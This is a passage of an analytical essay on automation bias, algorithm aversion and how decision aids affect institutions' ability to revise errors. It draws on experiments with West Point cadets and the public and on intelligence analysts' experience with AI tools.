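# Whether automated decision aids reduce an institution's capacity to revise its past decisions

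## What it takes for an institution to revise a decision

Automated decision aids are computer programs that help officials decide individual cases. A judge may receive a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, a welfare office a list of claims that look fraudulent, and an army headquarters a set of possible targets. The program supplies a score, flag, classification or recommendation, and a person formally decides, so some writers call these programs decision-support systems. An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without any member of staff judging the case, as when a computer stops a payment and prints the letter.

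The line between decision aids and automated decisions is less clear in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual scheme, in which a human is in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring, and intervening in exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). When a human is on the loop, any decision nobody reviews is in effect automated, and a clerk who approves hundreds of flags a day with one keystroke may be in the loop only nominally. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) also apply "automated decision-making" to systems that make, support or inform decisions, so a finding about automated decisions may well concern software that others would call an aid.

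Every institution gets some cases wrong and has to go back to them. Revision means changing an earlier judgement, record or rule because of new evidence or a discovered error. The worry about decision aids is that staff who rely on them will revise less, while the hope is that software that records everything will make mistakes easier to find.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated output. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite other evidence against it. For example, a benefits clerk might stop a payment because of a false fraud flag, even though a payslip in the file disproves it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system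 did not flag it, as when a clerk overlooks an obvious underpayment.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people lose confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even when they have seen it outperform the human. Staff who distrust the software may therefore dismiss a correct warning that an old decision was wrong.

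An override is a staff decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. A high override rate proves little on its own, because overrides may correct the aid's errors or introduce new ones. The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a clearer measure, taken from an earlier review. It counts the cases in which a person judged correctly without the aid, then saw its wrong output and switched to it.

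The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. Some researchers argue that poorer human judgement could weaken institutional accountability over time, but the report calls such possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that nobody yet has good methods for detecting the aggregate effects.

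### Five steps, and two kinds of learning

Part of the difficulty is that revising a decision takes several people and several separate acts. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because its software has matched her to a job held by somebody else with the same name. To put this right, staff have to complete five steps:

1. Noticing the error: a clerk sees that the employer's record carries a different date of birth.
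2. Reporting it to those who own the decision: she tells the fraud team, which stopped the payments.
3. Reopening the decision: the fraud team puts the closed case back under review.
4. Correcting it: the office restores the payments and pays the arrears.
5. Changing the rule or tool that produced it: the office stops the software from matching on names alone.

The office can fail at any of these steps and still do the others well. Many offices presumably complete the fourth step and pay the woman without correcting the software, which then makes the same match the next month.

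The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön gave names to that difference. In their 1978 definitions, which the profile *Chris Argyris* quotes, single-loop learning takes place when an organisation detects and corrects an error while keeping its present policies and objectives. Double-loop learning takes place when the correction changes the underlying norms, policies or objectives. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that switches the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees. If the thermostat could question that setting, it would be engaged in double-loop learning.

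In the benefits office, the first four steps need only a single loop. The fifth begins the second loop. Barring matches on names alone changes a rule, and asking whether a match should ever stop a payment before somebody has telephoned the claimant questions the assumption behind the rule. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a common failure to go this far, the "learning gap". After an incident, the organisation adds another prohibition ("do not do that again") without asking which variable it had misjudged.

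Long before AI was a common concern, Argyris thought that organisations reduced their own capacity to revise decisions. He argued that they tend to correct known errors that pose little threat to anyone, and sometimes a threatening error if hiding it would be worse. They tend not to correct an error when doing so would violate their own norms or when its discovery would expose a cover-up. He mentions employees who watched an information system produce errors and let them through while the costs grew. This account is plausible but rests on a narrow base of research, since, according to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of the work on his models.

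Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions stay able to correct their technology choices, also distinguishes the capacity to revise from its use in a given episode. A route for correction can be sound even if no incident has yet required it, and cancelling a system does not demonstrate learning, because the cause may have been a budget cut or a change in price. Tran asks for a traceable link from a particular concern to a named decision-maker's response and, where the concern was justified, to a change in practice. That link can be missing because nobody recorded the evidence, because it reached people without the authority to act, or because someone with authority knew and chose to do nothing. Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to illustrate that authority and means are both necessary. One has a committee that can suspend a system but no safe way to run the service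 without it, while the other could switch easily but does not require anyone to consider a complaint.

### Accuracy and revision can move in opposite directions

A decision aid can make an institution more accurate but worse at correcting its mistakes. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year, and staff working alone get 1,000 wrong and later correct 60% of those. With an aid, they get fewer wrong but correct only 30% of them, perhaps because they see less reason to doubt the result.

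| | Errors at first decision | Share later corrected | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| With an aid | 500 | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| With a less accurate aid | 600 | 30% | 180 | 420 |

Both aids look good on the usual measure, with 95% and 94% of first decisions right against 90% for staff alone. Yet the less accurate one leaves more people with a wrong decision for good. The number of standing errors is the number of original errors multiplied by the share that nobody corrects, so at a 30% correction rate the break-even point is 400 divided by 0.7, or about 571 errors. An aid that halves the correction rate in this way has to prevent about 43% of first errors merely to leave the same number standing. (Standing errors are not the whole of the harm, of course. A family that gets its money back after three months has still gone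 three months without it, and the aid spares hundreds of families that.)

Skitka measured a similar divergence in the laboratory. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that prompted them, and all had gauges and a map that they knew were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Overall, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while the unaided group missed 0.18, and they followed the wrong instruction 3.92 times out of six. Compared with the unaided group, they got roughly eleven more events right where the aid was correct and six fewer where it was silent or wrong. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 81% reliable at notifying them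 when the true figure was 94%.

The participants were students at a simulator with seconds to respond, and the experiment measured whether they caught an error as it happened, which is only the start of the five steps. It did not directly test whether people reopen a closed file, but it shows that a higher score can conceal a loss in error-catching. Better software may not fix the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

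### How an aid could weaken revision, or help it

Automated decision aids do harm most directly when staff defer to them. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments made no consistent difference. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but this finding is weaker than the one about effort because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random. An office creates the same obstacle when its software accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification for an override.

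Professionals also defer to automated aids. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Staff may also keep the answer already on file because they fear blame or because the record misleads them. A clerk can blame the software for a wrong flag she followed, but not for a correct one she overrode. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accordingly lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that overriding should not harm anyone's career where managers count cases per hour. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that airline pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had never been present. If officials do the same, their written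 reasons will cite evidence that nobody saw, and the decision will look better supported on review than it was. Staff who no longer work through cases unaided may also lose the ability to tell that an answer is wrong.

However, an aid can leave a log for auditors to examine, which a supervisor's hunch does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that people who review a system's overall performance need a record of actions, not of predictions. Auditors could not tell from a list of scores whether the clerk opened the file. Li and Zhao acknowledge a drawback of their own proposal for recording failures, which is that a durable history attributing each mistake to a person can discourage people from admitting mistakes. A log might therefore help the fourth and fifth steps while damaging the second.

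The other possible benefit is that the office can recheck many decisions at once. Once a clerk discovers the fault in the name-matching, the office can search for every payment it stopped for the same reason. It couldn't do this if twenty clerks had each made different kinds of mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work on labelling text that found more systematic errors when people reviewed software's suggestions and more random ones when they worked alone. But systematic errors are also harder to notice, because a second reader who has seen the same suggestion will tend to agree with the first, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

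### Why a case needs a baseline

Judging whether an automated aid made an institution worse at revising its decisions requires knowing how well the same institution, or a similar one, revised them without the aid. An uncorrected error does not by itself show that the aid was to blame, because institutions also leave errors uncorrected without one. Institutions relied on outdated records, like the target record behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, before they had automated aids.

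Argyris describes a newspaper whose top managers were rivals and hoped that a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year later some errors had disappeared, while the more difficult ones had become harder to see inside the new system. The rivalry predated the system, but the system hid the rivalry's effects and, the managers admitted, made them less likely to be dealt with. The case is useful because Argyris knew the newspaper before and after the change, but it is one consultant's account, and he had doubted the remedy from the start.

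Counting corrections before and after an aid arrives is not enough to show whether staff have become worse at revising decisions. In the invented office, staff without the aid corrected 600 errors and missed 400. If the aid prevents 450 of the errors they would have corrected and 50 of those they would have missed, 500 errors remain, of which staff correct 150, or 30%, and miss 350. These figures match the second row of the table, but staff are no worse at revision, because the aid has mostly removed errors that were easy to catch. To distinguish this from deference, one has to compare how staff with and without the aid handle the same errors, as Skitka did by giving both groups the same six events.

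Outside a laboratory, the number of errors is also unknown. An office that has stopped noticing mistakes will record fewer of them, so its figures will improve. The remedy is to have people decide a random sample of closed cases again, without seeing the aid's output or the earlier result.

When an institution scores its software against its own past decisions, those decisions may contain the errors it ought to be looking for. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images with and without AI. By the original labels, seeing the AI's output changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. By an independent standard, applied to the 27 unambiguous images, the counts were 61 and 40. Some of the drop in the counts may come from the smaller set of images.

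## Experiments with cadets and the public: who changes an identification after advice

The simplest kind of revision is one person changing an answer she has just given because somebody tells her it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a second opinion from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. In 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army. They published the comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?*

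### The aircraft task

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with a clear view and no time limit, and found out each time whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either ten or seven seconds to answer and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

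In each round the participant first answered "friendly" or "enemy". A supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification. The participant read either that this adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. She then saw her first answer again and was asked for a final one.

The researchers varied the adviser, the description, and whether the advice was right or wrong, with two options for each, and assigned the eight combinations at random. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

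Half of the eight combinations carried wrong advice, so the adviser was right only about half the time, however well tested it was said to be. That is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers, so anyone who could recognise the aircraft at all did best to ignore the advice. The survey's wording gave participants no hint of this. The adviser's accuracy and the lack of any warning about it affect all the results that follow.

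In both studies, people who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so neither study can show how often people correct themselves on a second look. The experiments can compare a machine's advice only with a human analyst's, not with no advice.

### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

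Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to depend on how much they knew about it. People who knew nothing would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved. The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. To test it, they combined three measures into an index from 0 to 1: a two-question quiz, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming and AI products.

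The results fit the predicted curve. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. The curve was steeper for familiarity with AI alone, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

The downward half of the curve is weaker than it looks, partly because there is little evidence on people who know a great deal about AI. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients imply that the 16% figure corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom of the index. The hump is not just a product of the equation, though, because the raw averages also peak near the middle and then decline.

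The curve also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A lower rate among the knowledgeable could mean that they saw through bad advice, or that they ignored good and bad advice alike. An appendix to the study helps to separate these explanations by comparing changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of these changes were improvements for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70% were for those who knew most. Indiscriminate switching would produce 50%, since the advice was right half the time. This is the best evidence in either study that some people revise better, rather than just less often. But it is only a correlation, and the people at the top of the index probably differed from the rest in other ways.

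Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The perfect scorers changed their answer about 24% of the time when the advice came from a human analyst whom the survey described as well tested, and about 20% of the time when it came from an AI with the same description. Some apparent deference to AI is therefore ordinary deference to a colleague who seems to know better.

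### West Point cadets compared with the public

The course director of West Point's compulsory introduction to international relations invited 529 cadets to take the test for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and 236 finished it. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Those people answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

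To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. They counted how often participants switched their answer to match wrong advice from the AI. Cadets did this in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

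The second pair is about twice as high because its denominator is smaller. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds in which the AI gave advice, including those in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. The model used only the rounds with wrong advice. Random assignment made about half the advice wrong, so halving the number of rounds gives nearly the same result as the model.

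| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant switched to match wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (about half) | about 18% | about 8% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of rounds with right advice (about half) | about 90% | about 89% |

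The rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are harder to interpret. The researchers describe them as rejection of correct advice, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. But the percentages are again shares of all rounds, including the half in which the advice was wrong. As shares of the rounds with correct advice, they would be about 90% for both groups. That is too high to be the rate at which people refused a correction, because even someone who guessed every time would have been right in about half of those rounds and had nothing to correct.

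The way the researchers coded the answers probably explains this. They defined following the advice as switching to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly answers "enemy", reads that the AI's advice is also "enemy" and keeps her answer. Because she did not switch, she seems to be counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, most of the people counted as averse were right from the start. The same problem affects the findings that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that cadets and the public were equally averse.

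Even the higher figures for automation bias probably understate how often people gave up a right answer, because they include rounds in which the participant was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with her. The stricter measure leaves those rounds out, and the totals published in *Stuck on Suggestions* allow a rough estimate of it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, cadets abandoned a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true rates may differ, but the gap between cadets and the public would remain large.

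### Why the cadets held firm

The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. All cadets study the use of AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 year was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on the knowledge quiz and were more sceptical of AI. On whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, cadets disagreed by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by 26.6 points.

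However, the statistical model gives little support to the idea that the cadets made fewer errors because they knew more about AI. Being at West Point predicted fewer errors, but scores on the AI index, trust in AI and accuracy in practice did not. The model allowed only for a steady rise or fall in errors with knowledge, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey.

Several other explanations are possible. The public came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, against 72% of the cadets. In the three years between the surveys, people commonly encountered chatbots that state falsehoods fluently, which may have taught many young people caution without academy training. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. This is true of the first answer, but willingness to trust an AI's second opinion could easily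 have changed.

Another problem is that the public scored only 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing, even with clear pictures and unlimited time. Some participants may not have understood the task or cared about it. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting somebody else's guess, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may be indifference. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft are a crude test of ability.

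The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The public hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in training. The researchers view the cadets' response favourably, because West Point teaches them to trust a system as far as its testing justifies.

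It is sensible to trust an adviser more when it is described as well tested, but in this experiment the description was uninformative because that adviser was wrong as often as the other. In an army, the people who certify the software supply the description. If their tests were poor, an officer who trusts a system because it passed them will catch fewer of its mistakes. Training of this kind therefore makes the quality of the testing matter more.

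### Two sets of switching rates

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In its tables, the public switched in 23% of rounds and the cadets in 14%. In its text, the rates are 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, and the comparisons between well-tested and untested advisers correspond to these lower rates.

The tables cover 6,254 rounds for the public and 2,072 for the cadets. This is about eight ninths of all rounds, which matches the share in which participants received advice. The text does not define a different base. Adding the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the tables' figures only to about 20% and 12%, so it does not explain the gap. The discrepancy matters for estimating how often people revise, but less for comparing the groups, because the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public by either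 set of figures.

### Resisting bad advice and refusing correction

Participants answered before they saw any advice, so switching an answer meant revising their own earlier judgement. A low switching rate is therefore ambiguous, because a participant who never changed an answer would show no automation bias but would also keep every mistake she made.

The researchers describe the cadets' lower rate as "greater reluctance to revise decisions regardless of the treatment", which could be a strength or a weakness. They also acknowledge that participants who keep their answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI. Refusing good advice can be fatal, as when, by their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from their own combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

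Separating the two requires the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice and the share of right first answers that they abandoned after wrong advice. The totals in the table give a fair estimate of the second share for both groups, but almost no information about the first, because the aversion figure combines people who refused a correction with people who did not need one. The test therefore supports the claim that cadets are harder to mislead, but does not show whether they are also harder to correct.

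A training course that taught officers to distrust every recommendation would eliminate the measured automation bias, but it would also make a decision aid useless for finding errors in their own work. The nine-country survey suggests that people can tell good recommendations from bad ones more reliably, since those who knew more about AI made better changes, at least among people who were weak at the task. Nobody has yet reported the same analysis for cadets.

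### Other experiments with military personnel

Two other experiments also found little sign that military personnel defer to software, though neither involved revising an answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

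Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

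The comparison he describes, between two sources of information, shows that participants did not favour the machine. But a person can trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many bad targets from both. Measuring over-reliance directly would require knowing how many wrong recommendations people approved, as in the aircraft test. The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous, because an explanation that makes people readier to approve helps only if the recommendation is sound.

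*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. The trainees watched filmed scenes of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot, using a mouse to control a remote gun. Some clips had labels naming what was on the screen, like those that object-recognition software adds to video, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the decisions.

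The researchers think the trainees trusted what they saw. That fits the nine-country survey, in which people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, when less of the aircraft was visible. The result may be less reassuring for an officer reading a summary of intercepted calls, who has no image to check. With only 81 participants, the Australian experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

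### From one person's second answer to an institution's

West Point cadets are not serving officers, and Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Serving analysts work on a problem for far longer than ten seconds and can ask colleagues for more evidence. More time could help them catch a wrong recommendation, but they also have months to get used to a system that is usually right, whereas participants in the aircraft test saw at most ten pieces of advice, half of them wrong.

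The test also leaves out omission errors. The adviser always either offered an identification or was unavailable, and participants could not change their answer in rounds without advice. An institution that relies on software to flag its past mistakes is exposed to omission errors, because a file the software does not flag may never be reviewed.

Participants also committed themselves to an answer before they saw the AI's, which favoured independent judgement. An official using a targeting system or fraud detector usually starts from its output, and may have no earlier judgement of her own to compare it with. An office could copy the experiment by asking staff to record a view before they see the score. This would take more time per case, and the results here suggest that many people would still defer to the score.

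Changing an answer in the experiment was easy. Participants had made the mistake themselves a few seconds earlier, no one else had acted on it, and one click corrected it. In an institution, a person who notices an error may have to correct a superior, reopen a file that another department has closed, and explain why she didn't notice sooner. The aircraft test covers the first of the five steps and a very easy version of the fourth. No participant had to report an error to anyone or ask for a change to the software that had given the wrong advice.

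## Intelligence analysts and automated analysis tools

An intelligence analyst seldom learns whether she was right as quickly as a participant in the aircraft test does. Her estimate is a reasoned judgement about something uncertain, such as whether a government is building a weapon, and years may pass before anyone can check it. Meanwhile colleagues cite it, ministers base plans on it, and new reports arrive that may or may not fit it. To revise the estimate, the agency has to issue another that departs from it, which agencies found hard long before they had analysis software.

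### Iraq: how estimates resisted revision without software

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein still had chemical and biological weapons, but he had no stockpiles. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the official inquiries in 2006, wrote that confirmation bias "was rampant". Analysts did not test alternative hypotheses, and they ignored negative evidence, meaning the absence of signs they should have seen if the weapons existed. Jervis thought the inquiries had many of the same faults.

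Jervis thought it was reasonable for the analysts to suspect that Saddam still had something to hide, since he had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes from inspectors and went on obstructing them. Better analysis would probably have made the estimates less confident without reversing them. Less confident estimates would still have been easier to revise, because an analyst can more easily change her mind about something she called probable than about something she stated as fact.

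The US Senate committee that investigated the estimates in 2004 also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts based new judgements on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty, so the estimates came to seem more certain with reuse. The CIA was slow to reassess them even after the invasion, when searchers found no stockpiles. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that managers had forced analysts who pressed for a reassessment out of their office. Decision aids played no part in this case, in which the agency punished analysts for reporting an error.

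Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015, sets standards for finished analysis at American intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to state whether a major judgement agrees with or departs from earlier published analysis, and to explain how new information or different reasoning led them to it. It also requires them to express uncertainty and consider alternatives, and Jervis listed failures to do both.

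This rule applies when someone writes a new product. It does not require anyone to revisit an old estimate that no customer has asked about, and it does not cover the underlying databases. For example, an analyst wrote a note on the Minab site in 2019, but the target record stayed out of date.

### What intelligence staff recall about their tools

Direct evidence on analysts who use automated tools is scarce, and the most detailed comes from interviews. *Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, reports early results from a study they ran at Sonalysts, a company that does research for the US Navy. They used the critical incident technique, asking each participant to describe a particular event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool instead of asking for general opinions. The first nine naval stories described four gains in trust and five losses, and the full set grew to 30 incidents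 from 29 people who had worked across the US military and intelligence agencies.

On an aircraft carrier training off the coast of Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat while the supervisor was briefly away. The officer in charge of the ship's defence nearly called the crew to battle stations, then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's position, the range and other intelligence. The software was set to give each track the most dangerous identity it could not rule out, but the sailor did not know this and nothing on the display explained it.

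Other information let the officer catch the error quickly, but he or she lost confidence in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win it back with correct calls. The sailor became afraid to make decisive calls. Assuming the worst may be a sensible default in a war zone, but the crew needs to know about it. Dorton and Harper do not mention whether anyone changed the setting or taught sailors about it.

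Understanding how a tool worked was a factor in eight of the nine stories, including all five losses of trust. Errors and false alarms were a factor in only three of those five losses. A ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool. Search-and-rescue planners could not find the errors in a mapping product because they did not understand the theory behind it. But analysts who understood an algorithm kept trusting it after it gave wrong answers because they knew why it had failed. One signals intelligence collector learned to use a system for tips about what to examine and to discount its classifications.

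Users do not always regain trust in a tool after it fails. MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, quotes another user from Dorton and Harper's research who spent hours a day searching a tool's reports for relevant information. The user began using the tool less often, and its poor interface kept trust from recovering after an incident. People presumably regain trust by seeing a tool get things right, which they will not see if they have stopped using it.

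### Where the incidents touch on revision

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents to see how other people's dealings with a tool had affected the user's trust in it. He found 27 such influences, 17 of which preceded any use of the tool and concerned whether users had helped to design it or who had labelled its training data. One participant recalled that the analysts who labelled the data could not rate their confidence or answer "I don't know". Their doubts were therefore lost before the tool produced anything, much as the doubts about Iraq were lost in layering.

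Several of the other incidents involve steps in revising a decision. Two participants lost trust in a tool because colleagues who depended on it no longer kept up the knowledge needed to notice its errors. Another wanted to report a problem but did not know how to reach the developers, and complained instead to colleagues in the same branch, who "basically just commiserated". A participant who could shout across the hallway for a fix trusted the tool more.

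In one incident, a team needed a month or longer to work out the actual answer to a question that an AI tool had already answered. The team's figure differed from the AI's, and it was a range, which was less satisfying to people who had already "latched on" to the earlier output. The team in effect had to tell these people to inform their bosses that they had been wrong. That is unpleasant with or without software, but the tool probably made it harder here because its early answer had circulated for weeks before the careful one existed. A colleague's hasty guess could have done the same damage, though people might have been less attached to it.

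The software was sometimes more accurate than the analysts. Analysts at another organisation told one participant that an output must be wrong, but it later proved correct. An analyst who has settled on a view could benefit from a source that does not share it, and such sources were scarce before the Iraq war. Another participant could not tell whether a tool had missed something or whether it had flagged it and a person had ignored the flag. Without knowing which happened, an agency cannot tell whether to change the software or the way staff use it.

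The interviews rely on recollection, and Dorton and Harper asked only about events that had changed someone's trust. They show that such events happen but not how often, and they leave out tools that worked unremarkably for years. Dorton also concedes that some of the influences may have less to do with trust than with whether a tool was fit for the job.

### Telling decision-makers what rests on software

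A minister who reads an estimate usually cannot see which parts of it depend on AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied this problem in 2023 and 2024 for GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports assessments for senior ministers. They gathered evidence from British assessment bodies, agencies and departments for seven months. They concluded that agencies that did not use AI risked losing authority as the volume of information grew, but also found that AI could worsen bias and uncertainty and make it difficult for analysts to explain the limits of their evidence.

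Their recommendations included standard wording for AI-related uncertainty, training for both analysts and decision-makers, and accreditation of the systems. They also proposed short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings where a decision rests on AI-enriched intelligence. Because the briefings are optional, a leader who sees no reason to doubt the software is unlikely to ask for one. These measures mainly concern how an assessment is first presented. They would make a later retraction easier to explain, but they do not make anyone responsible for looking for assessments to retract.

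AI also makes it harder for analysts to explain a change of judgement, as Directive 203 requires. Suppose a tool estimates in March that there is an 80% chance a factory makes missile parts, then lowers the estimate to 55% in June. The analyst has to say what new information or different reasoning led to the change, but the developers may have retrained the model in April while nothing changed at the factory. Unless the agency records which version produced each estimate, she may look for an event at the factory to explain a change caused by retraining. An estimate that stays at 80% all year can also look like repeated confirmation when the tool has only processed the same old photographs again.

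### Two experiments near intelligence work

Hood (2023), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, studied people working with an AI agent that recommended settings for their user interface. Self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept its recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, and a later survey suggested that they did so consciously. This shows that presentation can affect acceptance, but users don't have to defend a screen setting to a superior a year later, as an analyst may have to defend a judgement about an adversary.

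A doctoral dissertation on automation bias in military cyber-intelligence comes closer to analysts' work. Its central experiment had 156 participants, who worked on material from signals, geospatial or open-source intelligence at two levels of ambiguity. One group got questions that challenged the AI's output, another got a method for generating alternative scenarios, and a third got aids to reasoning about probability, while a control group got no help against automation bias. The challenging questions worked best, raising the accuracy of decisions by 13 percentage points (1.3 standard deviations) over the control group. They helped most when the material was ambiguous.

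The dissertation's abstract does not identify the participants, who could have been serving analysts, students or people recruited online. The result would mean something different for each group. Participants who had known for years how often their tool was right might have reacted differently to being told to argue with it.

The dissertation also describes 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts working alone had an average detection score of 0.463, the AI alone 0.385, and the two together 0.713. If these scores are the shares of attacks detected, and if analysts and AI missed attacks independently of each other, pooling their alarms would catch about 67%. The reported 71% is slightly higher, so there is no sign that the analysts became less vigilant because the AI had raised no alarm. Detection scores alone do not show how many false alarms the pair raised.

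Another part of the dissertation uses a computer model of 100 scenarios, in which the rate at which bias spread between simulated people predicted escalation better than the AI's accuracy did. The results depend on how the model's designer made the simulated people behave, so they cannot establish that real agencies pass errors along in the same way.

There are reasons to be cautious about the whole cyber-intelligence dissertation. It is on Zenodo, a repository that accepts uploads without peer review. Its author, Pokorny, also claims four original theoretical contributions in a separate dissertation on AI and deterrence, an unusual output for one doctoral researcher. Until other researchers examine the data or repeat the experiment, the 13-point gain is best treated as a promising idea to test.

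### Deskilling and groupthink

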